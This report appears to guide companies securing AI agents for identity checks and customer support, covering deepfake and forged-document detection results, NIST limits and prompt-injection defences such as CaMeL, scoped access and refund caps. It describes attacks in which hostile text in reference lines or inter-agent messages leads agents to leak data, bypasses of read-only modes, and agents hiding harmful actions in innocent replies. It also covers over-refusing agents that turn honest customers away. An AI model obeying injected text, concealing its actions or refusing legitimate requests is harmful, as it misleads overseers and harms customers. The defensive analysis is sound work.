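Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026), in *Beyond Generation*, tested whether six general vision-language models could tell 50 real portraits from 350 made by seven image generators. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best, with an average accuracy of 78.8%. ByteDance's Seed 1.6 did worst, at 56.8%, and guessing would give about 50%. On portraits from Google's Gemini 3, the six models averaged 50.4%.

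The generators made every fake portrait from a text description. The results therefore apply better to invented people than to face swaps that imitate a particular victim. Newer models may be better at detecting fakes, but those fakes will also come from newer generators.

The models' explanations are a poor guide to whether their verdicts are right. One of the researchers checked the reasons the models gave for ten of the images and found no invented flaws, even when the verdict was wrong. Four of the six models judged one generated portrait to be real in all five runs. An employee who reads only an agent's plausible summary could easily approve the same face.

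Salamon and colleagues didn't test dedicated detectors. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 systems, including both dedicated detectors and general models, on 79 fake and 21 genuine images. The table shows all five commercial detectors and four of the seven general models.

| System | Type | Fakes caught | Genuine images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | Commercial detector | 99% | 14% |
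| Reality Defender | Commercial detector | 84% | 10% |
| TruthScan | Commercial detector | 35% | 0% |
| Hive | Commercial detector | 30% | 0% |
| Sightengine | Commercial detector | 25% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | General model | 90% | 100% |
| Gemini | General model | 52% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General model | 35% | 0% |
| GPT | General model | 23% | 10% |

GLM-5.2 caught most of the fakes by calling almost everything fake. The two best commercial detectors clearly beat the general models, but the other three caught no more fakes than Claude did, so a company can't assume that a specialised product works.

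TruthScan gave a fake image a higher score than a genuine one in about 92% of possible pairs, but it missed two-thirds of the fakes at its default setting, partly because of where the cut-off was set. A lower cut-off would catch more fakes but also flag more genuine images, so the company should choose it using images from its own customers.

This was a small stress test. The researchers picked 100 difficult images, 78 of which were no more than 256 pixels on their longer side, and ran each system once. An identity app can require much better pictures. The results are good evidence that these products differ widely, but they can't be used to predict how often any of them would fail at a particular bank.

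### Liveness and forged documents

General models did poorly at liveness detection too. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues asked 16 open models to score still images from four collections of genuine faces, printed photographs and screen replays. They measured each model's error as the average of the share of attacks it accepted and the share of genuine faces it rejected. The best model had an average error of 31.1%, and several were close to the 50% that guessing would give. InternVL3-8B had an error of 9.2% on one collection and 47.3% on another, so a good result in one setting does not reliably predict the result in another.

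In the same study, the researchers trained a small classifier on InternVL3-8B's output probabilities. Its error was 16.2% when the training and test images came from the same collection, and 36.0% when they came from different ones. They also fine-tuned models for the task and report the best results so far on unfamiliar collections. Specialised training helps, but a buyer should still test the product on the phones its customers use. The models without specialised training did somewhat better on morphs, with a best average error of 19.4%.

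Das and colleagues report a study of identity cards that measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the cut-off where software accepts fakes as often as it rejects genuine cards. General models not trained for the task had rates above 45%. A small model that the researchers trained on Chilean and Mexican cards had rates of 0.93% on Chilean cards and 5.99% on Mexican ones, but its results on synthetic European passports were unstable.

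Small changes to the text, such as a new birth date, are harder to find. In *FantasyID*, Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) printed ID cards with invented designs and real people's faces, photographed them with three devices, and made digitally altered versions. Leading forgery detectors struggled to detect the alterations. *Detecting Text Manipulation in Images using Vision Language Models* (2025) used this collection to compare OpenAI's GPT-4o with open models and with two models fine-tuned to find image manipulation. According to Das and colleagues, GPT-4o clearly beat the open models, and the fine-tuned models failed to generalize to identity documents. A general model can therefore be the better choice when a specialized model was trained on other kinds of images.

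No entry in a 2025 competition reliably located small text changes once the forger had blended the edges. Checking the document's chip avoids this problem, because an altered date on the page won't match the signed date on the chip.

All these figures may be too optimistic or too pessimistic for real passports, since researchers can rarely share genuine documents. Das and colleagues found only one public collection with material from real identity documents, and it consists of small patches from Spanish cards. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026) adds that researchers in this field had mostly used generative AI for supporting tasks, such as producing portraits or personal details. The older tests therefore include few wholly generated documents. When Das and colleagues tried publicly available detection models on newly generated cards, even the strongest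 accepted over 25% at strict settings.

### NIST's limits and the gap for video injection

In SP 800-63A-4, Temoshok and colleagues set these limits, which a private company can use as a minimum when it compares suppliers:

| Check | Limit on accepting an impostor or a fake | Limit on rejecting a genuine applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Face matching against one portrait | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Liveness | Below 7% of attacks | No separate figure |
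| Automated document check | 10% of fraudulent documents | 10% of genuine documents |
| Video injection defences | No figure | No figure |

The document limit is lenient because a company that relied on this check alone could accept one forgery in ten. The rules also require the software to compare the machine-readable zone with the printed details, which the validation code described earlier already does.

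NIST added controls for injected and forged media in the current revision. A company must look for signs of a false source, such as a virtual camera, an emulator or a phone whose owner has removed its built-in restrictions. It must analyse all submitted media for manipulation and send them over an authenticated, protected connection. NIST recommends, but does not require, device attestation and a search for traces of known generators. In a video call, the employee must make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to pass an object in front of their face.

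The rules require the company to test its image-analysis software on available forgeries and genuine media, and to record what the software missed. They set no pass mark for injection, so two companies could comply with very different miss rates.

Standards for testing injection defences are less mature than those for liveness. NIST can require a liveness test under ISO/IEC 30107-3, an established international standard for presentation attacks. The European standards body CEN published a technical specification for injection, CEN/TS 18099, in 2024, and work has begun on an international standard, ISO/IEC 25456. *Virtual camera detection* calls the academic literature sparse even though companies already use these defences widely, so a buyer will find few independent error rates.

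A supplier's liveness certificate doesn't show whether the product resists injection attacks. The buyer should ask for a separate report that lists the devices used, where the testers inserted images, the kinds of forgery and the number of attempts. The buyer should also ask whether the test covered documents as well as faces.

### Why most flagged applicants can be genuine

Suppose 100,000 people apply for an account and 1% of them are fraudulent. Suppose also that the combined checks catch 95% of the fraudulent applicants and wrongly flag 2% of the genuine ones.

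| | Fraudulent | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 1,980 | 2,930 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 97,020 | 97,070 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only about 32% of the flags are correct (950 out of 2,930). The checks are fairly accurate, but there are 99 genuine applicants for every fraudulent one, so even a small error rate on genuine applicants produces many false alarms. If only 0.1% of applicants were fraudulent, the same checks would flag 95 fraudulent applicants and 1,998 genuine ones, and fewer than 5% of the flags would be correct.

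A document check that only just met NIST's limits would do worse. It would catch 900 fraudulent applicants, miss 100 and reject 9,900 genuine ones, so about 8% of the people it rejected would be fraudulent.

Small tests can't show whether a product is good enough. A detector that flags none of 21 genuine images in a test could still wrongly flag 13% of genuine applicants, or almost 13,000 people in this example. A company needs results from thousands of genuine applicants to tell a false-alarm rate of 2% from one of 3%.

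### Who reviews the flags

If the agent refuses everyone who is flagged, it turns away 1,980 honest people. Someone refused a bank account may have no way to receive wages or pay rent. A flag should therefore start a review, and the agent should not tell applicants they failed because of fraud.

At ten minutes a case, 2,930 reviews take about 490 hours, or roughly 12 weeks for one full-time employee. The reviewers will also make mistakes. Suppose they correctly clear 95% of the genuine applicants and recognise 90% of the frauds. They would still refuse 99 genuine applicants and approve 95 frauds that the software had caught, raising the number of frauds that get through from 50 to 145.

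Reviewers who look at the same photograph as the software are unlikely to do better. They need new evidence, such as a chip reading, a second document or a live video call. The company can add known fakes to the queue to measure whether reviewers still notice them after hours of mostly genuine cases.

Temoshok and colleagues require staff who compare faces or inspect documents to be trained, and to be reassessed every year. The face training has to cover relatives and twins. Under the same rules, a company can't refuse someone solely because an automated search found a similar face among its existing customers. An employee has to review the match first.

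Some people can't complete the normal process, for example because they have no passport, no suitable phone, or a disability that makes the liveness check impossible. The NIST rules recommend a trusted referee, a trained person who can help such applicants prove who they are by another method. A company that uses an agent needs to give applicants a way to reach a referee without having to persuade the agent.

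Some of the 50 frauds that nobody flagged will have used a real person's identity, and those people need a remedy too. NIST requires a notice to a validated address after successful proofing, with instructions for disputing the proofing. The company has to find that address independently, since a notice sent to an address the fraudster supplied would never reach the victim.

### Unequal error rates

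An average false-alarm rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose 10% of genuine applicants belong to a group with a false-alarm rate of 6%, and the rate for everyone else is about 1.6%. The overall rate is still 2%, but 594 of the 1,980 wrongly flagged people, or 30%, come from that group.

Differences this large occur in practice. The trained identity-card model above had an error rate more than six times as high on Mexican cards as on Chilean ones. In a large 2019 test of face-matching software, NIST found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Software has changed since then, so a buyer needs current results for the exact version it will use. Unlike false alarms, false matches make people in the affected group easier to impersonate.

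Temoshok and colleagues limit these differences for biometrics. The error rate for any group may be at most 25% higher than the overall rate, so a system that wrongly rejects 0.6% of all genuine faces may wrongly reject no more than 0.75% of genuine faces in any group. The tests must cover sex, age and skin tone where these affect performance, and the company must publish the results. The company can't meet the limit by setting a different cut-off for each group.

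This cap doesn't apply to document checks, where the difference may depend on the issuing country. A company can measure this difference from its own records by comparing, for each type of document, how many applicants the software flagged and how many of those a reviewer cleared. It should also count people who gave up after a flag, since a reviewer never clears them and they would otherwise look like detected fraud cases.

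## Limiting what the agent can read and do

Identity and document checks help a company decide whom to serve, but they don't limit what the agent can do for someone who has passed them, or for a stranger whose text has reached the model.

The four main ways a company can limit an agent, from strongest to weakest, are scoped access, separating the model that reads from the component that acts, fixed limits on money and account changes, and filters or training. Scoped access is the strongest because a model can't misuse records that its credential doesn't give it access to. Fixed limits are weaker than separation because they reduce a loss without preventing it. Filters and training are the weakest because they depend on a model detecting an attack. Employees can also approve individual actions under any of these designs.

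### Scoped access

The payments company's agent used one database account that could read all 2 million customers' records. Scoped access replaces that account with a credential for a single case. When customer 1204551 signs in and opens a chat, the application requests a credential limited to her customer number and the functions her case needs. The credential expires after, say, 15 minutes. The application attaches it to each tool call, so the model never sees it and can't request a wider one. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends that an agent's permissions never exceed the user's own, and that developers restrict them further where possible.

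The application should set these permissions before the model reads anything from the customer. If the model chose its own permissions after reading a ticket, the ticket's author could influence the choice. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that also sets permissions first, then checks every call.

**Row-level rules** make the database enforce the same limit. In PostgreSQL, a developer can attach a condition to the customers table, such as requiring the customer number in a row to match the one set for the current transaction. A query for all customers then returns one row. The table's owner and administrators normally bypass such rules, so the agent needs an ordinary database account. An agent that writes its own database commands could also change the customer number set for the transaction. In TrendAI's first ticket experiment, a read-only mode was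 bypassed in much the same way.

Narrow functions close that gap because the model no longer writes database commands. It picks a function and supplies a few values, and code builds and runs the command.

| Function | What the model supplies | What code supplies or checks |
|---|---|---|
| Show my details | Nothing | The customer number, and which fields to return |
| List my payments | A date range | The customer number, and a maximum of 90 days |
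| Request a refund | One payment from that list | Ownership, eligibility, amount and destination |
| Start a contact change | Nothing | The form, the identity check and the waiting period |

The functions should also leave out fields that the customer isn't allowed to see. In a test scenario in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the record of a customer who wanted a refund contained a critical risk rating, a watchlist flag and staff notes about earlier refunds. The refund policy disqualified her on these grounds and prohibited the agent from revealing them. A refund function could read the flags itself and return only "needs review", so the model would have nothing to reveal. Payments companies have another reason to do this, because many countries make it an offence to tip off a customer about a money-laundering report.

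The rules for such functions can be short. *LEANGUARD* (2026) includes a rule set for a retail support agent that covers 16 tools with 17 rules in 97 lines of code, plus some shared definitions. Before the agent changes an order, the customer must have logged in, own the order and have confirmed the change. The agent must also have read the order's status, and it can exchange each order only once.

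Enforcing rules in code can also help agents complete ordinary tasks. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built FORGE, a monitor that checks each tool call against written rules before it runs. They tested three models with simulated airline and retail customers but no attacks, and kept the same policy in the prompt whether or not FORGE was enforcing it. FORGE raised the share of tasks completed from 74.7% to 81.5% for airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail tasks. The typical check took less than a millisecond. FORGE returns the reason for blocking a call to the agent, so the gain probably came from agents correcting their mistakes.

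A monitor can enforce only the rules it has, and it has to see every tool call. Developers can have a language model translate a written policy into code, but Palumbo and colleagues warn that the translation may omit a condition. Someone who knows the policy needs to check the code.

Scoped access takes development time for every function and makes the agent less flexible. An agent that can see only one customer's records can't settle a dispute between two customers, so an employee has to handle those cases. A visitor who hasn't signed in gets only general information.

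Limiting the agent to the signed-in customer's account still leaves that account exposed. A thief who has stolen the customer's login can have the agent do anything it could do for the customer. A stranger can also send the customer a payment with instructions in the reference line, which the agent could follow while helping the customer.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the tools

Separating untrusted text from the agent's actions addresses the risk from the stranger's reference line. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns for doing this, based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action.

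| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Make the model pick the wrong action from the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer for its own document |
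| Dual LLM | One model plans and calls tools without seeing untrusted text, while another reads the text and has no tools | Change what the reading model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a program, which ordinary software then runs | Change values that the program handles |
| Context-minimization | The application deletes the customer's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the query that the model made from the message |

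The passport design in which a model without tools reads one document and returns fields to code is a simple form of map-reduce.

One of the case studies is a furniture shop's chatbot that answers questions, files returns and cancels orders. In the strictest version, developers write a list of permitted requests, and the application compares each message with the list and runs the closest match. This design also refuses honest customers whose requests the developers didn't anticipate. A looser version lets the model turn the message into a query, then deletes the message so that it can't affect how the model presents the result.

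The shop controls its own help pages, so its main risk is the customer's message. The payments company faces a second risk because its agent also reads text written by payers and forum members. Most of the patterns treat the user's request as trusted, so they do little against a dishonest customer, but scoped access limits what that customer can reach. Separation protects honest customers from text written by others.

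### CaMeL step by step

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a 2025 research system, uses the code-then-execute pattern. *CaMeLoT* (2026) clearly describes its parts. Suppose a landlord, signed in as a customer of the payments company, asks, "Which of last month's payments were rent? Send the list to my accountant." To answer, the system has to read the reference lines that the tenants and other payers wrote.

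1. **Plan.** A privileged model reads the landlord's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program that fetches the payments, picks out the rent, looks up the accountant's saved address and sends the list.
2. **Run.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. The privileged model doesn't see the payments.
3. **Read.** When the program needs the reference lines interpreted, the interpreter passes them to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns a fixed form of answer, such as yes or no for each payment.
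4. **Label.** The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Values derived from reference lines keep that label.
5. **Check.** Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy that the company has written in code. For example, the email policy may accept only an address from the landlord's saved contacts.

A hostile reference line could cause the quarantined model to mislabel a payment, and the accountant would receive an incorrect list. The line couldn't add a refund to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing that line.

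The labels matter most when the program has to take an important value from untrusted text. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an email example based on CaMeL, in which the quarantined model extracts the recipient's address from an untrusted message. Text injected into that message might change the address, but not the subject or body of the outgoing email. The address keeps its untrusted label, so a policy can block any email to it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) suggests a similar label for customer uploads, so that a value from an attachment can't trigger an irreversible action unless someone with authority makes an exception.

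### CaMeL's results and costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where several agents work together. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent used it. The policies in the fifth step were left empty, so these figures measure only the effect of the separation.

They also found that hostile text can become trusted when one agent passes it to another, even if each agent uses CaMeL correctly. In their example, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. A database agent fetched the records, one of which contained hostile text, and a coordinating agent had them summarised. The coordinator then put the summary into its instruction to a messaging agent, which treated the whole instruction as a trusted request and emailed the data to an outsider as well as the colleague. A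 company whose support agent hands cases to a separate refund agent could have the same problem.

When Peters-Gill and colleagues sent instructions and data between agents through separate channels, no attack in their benchmark succeeded. The agents completed fewer tasks as a result, though the drop was modest with the strongest models.

Figures for how much work CaMeL itself prevents are less settled. Tallam and Miller cite a completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in office, travel and banking tasks, but CaMeL's developers have since revised that early figure. Palumbo and colleagues used the same benchmark to test other rules that track where data came from. When the only defense was a prompt that repeated the user's request, agents completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks and attacks succeeded 14.1% of the time. FORGE's tracking rules reduced the attack success rate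 to 0.9%, but also reduced the task completion rate to 62.5%. A stricter set of rules was about as secure, but agents completed only 33.2% of tasks.

The loss is much larger than in the customer-service tests, where enforcement slightly increased the number of completed tasks. Checking that a customer owns an order rarely blocks legitimate requests, but many such requests depend on outside text, so a rule that blocks actions for that reason often stops them. A company should therefore use the tracking rules only for tools that move money, change accounts or send data out.

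CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences that rely on prompts or filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026), partly because the model has to write a whole program. Tallam and Miller, who work at the start-up SentinelAI, estimate that reading ten emails this way could take over ten seconds, though they base this on speeds for GPT-4, a much older model. They suggest saving plans for common requests. Since customers tend to ask for the same few things, a support team could go further and have developers write those plans, so that the privileged model only has to choose one.

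CaMeL assumes that the user's message is harmless. Tallam and Miller propose screening it for suspicious phrases. In customer support, scoped access is a better defense because it still works when the screening misses something.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a quick way to decide whether a design needs more protection. It lists three properties:

- the agent processes untrustworthy input
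- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

An agent should have at most two of these within one session. If it needs all three, it should not act without supervision, either through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". For example, a travel assistant that reads the web and holds private data would ask the user to confirm each booking.

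The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule's third property also covers changes to data. The rule therefore applies to the experiment in which an agent encrypted customers' email addresses without sending any data out.

A support agent that pays refunds usually has all three properties. The payments company could stop showing it forum comments, but the agent must still read the customer's message, which is also untrusted. It also needs access to the account and the power to pay. The company therefore needs to validate refunds. For a small refund, code that confirms the payment, its owner and the amount can be more reliable than a busy employee.

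Meta says the rule supplements least privilege. Meta published the rule less than six months before attackers began exploiting its Instagram recovery tool. The rule addresses prompt injection, so a recovery tool could comply with the rule and still send a reset link to the wrong address.

### Fixed limits and delays

Code can enforce a fixed limit regardless of the model's output. Suppose the payments company allows its agent to refund up to $100 per account in any 30 days, and up to $5,000 a day across all accounts. If every other control fails, the agent can pay out no more than $5,000 a day in wrongful refunds, and an attacker would need at least 50 accounts to take it all. The company can decide in advance whether it can afford that loss.

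If nobody noticed for 30 days, the loss could reach $150,000, spread over at least 1,500 accounts. The company therefore also needs an alarm that goes off before refunds reach the limit, for example when they pass $2,500 before noon.

The payment system has to keep the refund totals, since a model can miscount refunds or lack records of those made in other conversations. The system should reserve each amount before paying it. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests could both use the same remaining allowance. It should also add up partial refunds, so four payments of $100 count as $400.

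The company can base the limits on its normal business. If the agent usually pays 160 refunds a day averaging $25 each, it pays out $4,000, and a daily limit somewhat above that leaves room for busy days. Requests above either limit should go to an employee. If the agent refused them instead, an attacker who used up the daily limit would also block refunds for honest customers.

Holding each refund for 24 hours gives employees time to respond to an alarm about an unusual total and cancel suspicious refunds before the money leaves. Card refunds often take several days to arrive anyway, so most customers would hardly notice the delay.

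Daily limits are less useful against account takeovers. The Instagram attackers took over an average of at most about 450 accounts a day. On a service that large, a daily limit low enough to stop them would probably have blocked many honest people too. It also wouldn't have protected the owners of the accounts taken before the limit was reached. The waiting period and notices that protect a change of contact details work better because they apply to each account separately. Limits on reading have a similar weakness, since a company can sometimes recover money but can't take back a home address that an outsider has already seen.

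### Filters and model training

Filters and model training are easy to add to an existing system, and both reduce the number of attacks that reach the other controls.

But filters can block a lot of legitimate work. In *AgentVisor*, Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several defences on AgentDojo. With no attack under way, a filter based on the small language model DeBERTa cut the share of completed tasks from 85% to 40%. In a separate test, where attackers typed their instructions directly to the model, 82% to 97% of attacks succeeded despite the filter, depending on the type of attack. Success rates were similar with no defence. A company that counted only the messages this filter blocked might have thought it was working well.

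Ying and colleagues built AgentVisor, a defence that judges each tool call an agent proposes instead of the incoming text. A supervising component checks whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the action follows from the user's request, and whether details such as the recipient match that request. The component doesn't see the outside text, so hostile instructions there can't reach it directly. Attacks succeeded 0.65% of the time, and the agents completed only slightly fewer tasks than they did without a defence.

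The tests used only hand-written attacks and left out those that software optimises against a target. AgentVisor also gives the agent one chance to correct a rejected call, then runs the new version without checking it again. A company using this design for refunds should check the second attempt too.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attackers who adapt to published defences can bypass them, so filters tend to perform worse against a determined attacker than in published results.

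Instructions in the prompt can fail completely. In a small test by Palumbo and colleagues, a GPT-4.1-mini agent told not to leak data still sent secret merger plans to an attacker in all five trials. With rules enforced outside the model, it leaked nothing in any trial.

A filter is still useful as an alarm. Suppose the payments company receives 10,000 messages a day and its filter wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. Refusing every flagged message would turn away about 100 honest customers a day. The application could instead switch off the agent's tools for those conversations, let it answer general questions, and pass anything else to an employee.

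### When an employee should approve an action

Human approval is worth the time when an action is rare, expensive or hard to reverse, and the employee can get information that the code can't. Examples include refunds above the limit, disputes between two customers, closing an account that holds money, and recovering an account when every normal method has failed. A $12 refund that passes all the checks doesn't need an employee's approval.

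Tallam and Miller propose three levels of checks. The agent may read public or openly labelled data after a basic check of its source. A change within the user's own environment needs a quick confirmation if any part of it comes from untrusted data. Payments, emails to outsiders and other irreversible actions need full checks and approval with multi-factor authentication. In customer support, this third level would be too strict for small refunds, because a company can cap and delay them.

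Asking the customer to confirm an action can catch a refund that the agent proposed because of a stranger's text, since an honest customer can see that they never asked for it. It doesn't stop a dishonest customer, who will simply confirm, so it is not a substitute for an employee's approval. The application should show the proposed action on its own screen, because a manipulated agent could describe it wrongly in the chat. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that checking an action is fairly easy on a desktop but can be much harder by voice, so confirmation may be less reliable for agents that answer the phone.

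An employee who approves an action should see:

- the exact action, including the amount, the destination and whether the company can reverse it
- which identity check the customer passed, and when
- the relevant records, straight from the database
- the customer's original message and the source of any other text the agent used
- the rule or limit that sent the case for approval

The agent's summary can help the employee follow the case, but it shouldn't replace any of these. The approval should cover only the action on the screen, so a different amount needs a new approval. If nobody responds in time, the request should expire.

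Reviewers who see too many approval requests may stop reading them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite older research on mental fatigue and on people who ignore app notices they find annoying. They also cite findings that experts often ignore useful advice from algorithms, while lay users often rely on it too much. Tallam and Miller cite a 2016 article on security fatigue and warn that people approve prompts reflexively. These sources are good evidence that frequent prompts carry a risk, but they don't measure how often support staff approve a bad refund.

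Reviewing all 160 of the payments company's daily refunds at three minutes each would fill an employee's eight-hour day, and nearly every request would be routine. If only 20 cases a day needed approval, the employee could spend ten minutes on each and finish in three hours and 20 minutes. The company should also track how many requests its reviewers reject. If they almost never reject one, either the action doesn't need approval or they have stopped checking.

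### Whether an agent should have any power over credentials

In addition to these limits, a company can deny its agent access to passwords, registered email addresses and two-factor settings, mainly because a refund limit doesn't contain the loss once a thief controls the credentials. A separate route for the agent to change these settings also gives the company a second set of checks to maintain, and Instagram's faulty address check was on such a route. Sending customers to the normal settings page avoids the duplicate checks and takes a signed-in customer very little effort. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use this design in one of their examples, a support chatbot that refers customers to the settings panel to change a password.

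The main argument for giving agents some power is that some people can't use the self-service page, because they may be locked out or find the recovery process too confusing to finish alone. Meta reported 30% more recovered accounts in the US and Canada with its support agents. Without an agent, these people need a human help desk, and Clorox's lawsuit alleges that help desk staff reset passwords without any check. If ordinary code makes every security decision, an agent that starts the process may add little risk.

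The two sides disagree less if the agent uses the same account recovery function as the public page. A hostile message can then only start a recovery, which anyone could do from that page, and the usual checks and notices still apply. If the agent needs its own route, the company should not let it handle recovery until the company can maintain and test both routes equally well. Companies rarely publish account takeover rates for either design, so this judgement rests on reasoning and a few incidents.

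The payments company's agent should therefore give signed-in customers a link to the settings page and start the shared recovery function for those who are locked out. It should not be able to choose where a code goes, shorten a waiting period or switch off two-factor login.

### The payments company's agent, redesigned

| | Original agent | Redesigned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records within reach | 2 million | One, or none if the visitor hasn't signed in |
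| Database access | Queries on the customer table | Four narrow functions |
| Untrusted text | All of it goes to the model that calls the tools | A model without tools reads attachments, profile fields and reference lines; forum comments are left out |
| Refunds | No fixed limit | $100 per account in 30 days and $5,000 a day in total, after a 24-hour hold |
| Contact details | The agent changes them | The agent opens a form, and code handles the change |
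| Replies | Emailed to whoever opened the ticket | Account details appear only in the signed-in app |

The original map had fifteen open pairs of inputs and powers. Leaving out forum comments closes three, and removing the agent's power to change contact details closes four more. In the remaining eight pairs, hostile text from four inputs might still affect how the agent reads a record or requests a refund, but it can reach only one customer's record and a small amount of money.

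A stranger who opens a ticket without signing in now gets only general information, because the agent has no customer credential. An attacker who signs in to their own account can see their own record and request refunds on their own payments. To copy the whole customer table through the agent, they would have to sign in as each of the 2 million customers, whereas about 20,000 tickets would have been enough under the original design.

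The payment reference line is harder to deal with, because an honest customer is signed in when the agent reads it. A model without tools now reads the line and can return only a label, such as "rent" or "other". If the payer's text still caused the agent to request a refund, code would require the customer who received the money to approve it in the app. If that check failed too, the payer could take back no more than $100 from that account.

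The redesign makes the service worse for some people. Visitors who haven't signed in get less help, some useful forum advice no longer reaches the agent, and larger refunds wait for an employee's approval. The company also has to protect the code that issues credentials and counts refunds, because its estimate of the worst loss depends on both. The $5,000 figure covers only refunds that the agent pays without an employee's approval, not refunds that an employee wrongly approves or money that a thief moves through the normal app after taking over an account.

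## Testing an agent before launch and after each change

The payments company's new limits protect it only if they work as designed. A developer may have given the agent a database account that bypasses the row-level rules, or left a field in the refund function that the model can fill in freely. Tests should find such mistakes before an attacker does and check that honest customers still get help.

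### Forbidden outcomes that a program can check

The testers start by listing what must never happen, in terms that a program can check. For example, "No refund exists for another customer's payment" is either true or false after each run, while "The agent resists manipulation" is too vague to check.

| Forbidden outcome | What the program checks after each run |
|---|---|
| The agent reads another customer's data | Every row a tool returned has the signed-in customer's number |
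| The agent refunds the wrong payment | Each new refund matches an eligible payment that belongs to the requester |
| Refunds exceed the limit | Refunds that no employee approved total at most $100 per account in 30 days |
| Contact details change without approval | Each new address has a completed approval for that exact address |
| Account details leave the signed-in app | No outgoing email contains a customer's address, date of birth or payments |

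A data leak changes nothing in the customer table, so the program needs the tool log as well as the database.

An agent's reply is poor evidence of what it did. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then wrote a reply that gave no sign of it. Participants recorded 8,648 successful attacks, most of which a tester would have missed by reading only the replies.

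A second language model is also an unreliable judge of whether an attack worked. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared verdicts from GPT-5-mini, which saw only the agent's first response, with the AgentDojo benchmark's checks of whether an email was sent or money moved in its simulated accounts. GPT-5-mini caught every successful attack, but only 29% of the attacks on GPT-5 that it marked as successful had worked. A company could use such a model to pick out runs worth reading, and check its database to determine whether an attack succeeded.

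### A copy with fake customers

The test copy should have the same code, prompt, model version, tools and database permissions as the live system, but only invented customers. If each customer has a unique phone number and address, a program can search everything the agent sends out for another customer's details. Emails should go to a mailbox that the testers control, and refunds to the payment system's test mode. Permissions are the easiest part to get wrong. If the copy uses a narrower database account than the live system, the test can't show that the live agent has access to data it shouldn't.

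The testers should first replace the model in the copy with a short script that calls every tool with forbidden values, such as another customer's payment, an amount over the limit or an unapproved address. The script also sends two refund requests at the same moment. The code should block every forbidden call. This test takes minutes, gives the same result each time and doesn't depend on anyone thinking of a clever attack. A script like this would probably have found the faulty address check in Instagram's recovery route.

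Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, simulated a model under an attacker's full control and rated the harm of each action from 0 to 10. When the only defence was a list of permitted tools, attacks succeeded in 92% of runs, and 62% of runs included a severe action. When code tied each tool call to the user's task, attacks still succeeded in 23% of runs, but none was severe. These attacks did things like put a false statement in a report that the agent was allowed to write. A success rate alone would make the second design look dangerous, so testers should also record the severity of each successful attack.

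The script should also write the same value in several ways, since a check that blocks one form of an address may accept another. In the same simulation, single attacks succeeded 15% of the time against both a simple and a stricter version of the checks. When the attacker varied the values over 25 attempts, the simple version failed in 85% of cases and the stricter one in 31%. These percentages depend on assumptions about the attacker, and the tests with real models used only two small ones, so the study is better evidence for the method than for any particular failure rate.

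### Normal service and attacks in one test

With the model back in place, the testers need four kinds of case:

- ordinary requests, such as a customer asking for a refund on a duplicate payment
- honest requests that look suspicious, such as a customer who pastes in a scammer's message to report it
- dishonest customers who want money or data they aren't entitled to
- honest customers whose records contain hostile text from someone else

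In the last kind, the program should record for each run whether a forbidden outcome occurred and whether the customer got what they asked for. The second result matters because an agent can ignore the hostile text and still fail to complete the refund.

An agent that refuses everyone would get a perfect score on a test that counts only attacks. Suppose the payments company receives 10,000 messages a day, 10 of them hostile. Version A completes 95% of honest requests and lets 1% of attacks through. Version B refuses any case with an attachment or a reference line, so it completes 60% of honest requests and lets no attacks through. Version B scores better on the attack test, but compared with version A it would prevent only one successful attack every ten days and turn away about 3,500 more honest customers every day. If a successful attack costs the company a $100 refund, version A is clearly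 better. If a customer would lose their account, the company should add the missing check instead of choosing between the two versions.

Hofer and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem. Google's small Gemma3-4B model resisted more attacks than Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, but it also completed fewer ordinary tasks. It may have resisted some attacks only because it was bad at using tools.

### What no successes in 300 runs proves

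Running each attack once, as TrendAI did in its 2,600 passport runs, is not enough. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, some failed. An attack that works in 10% of runs has a 59% chance of going unnoticed in five runs and a 12% chance in 20.

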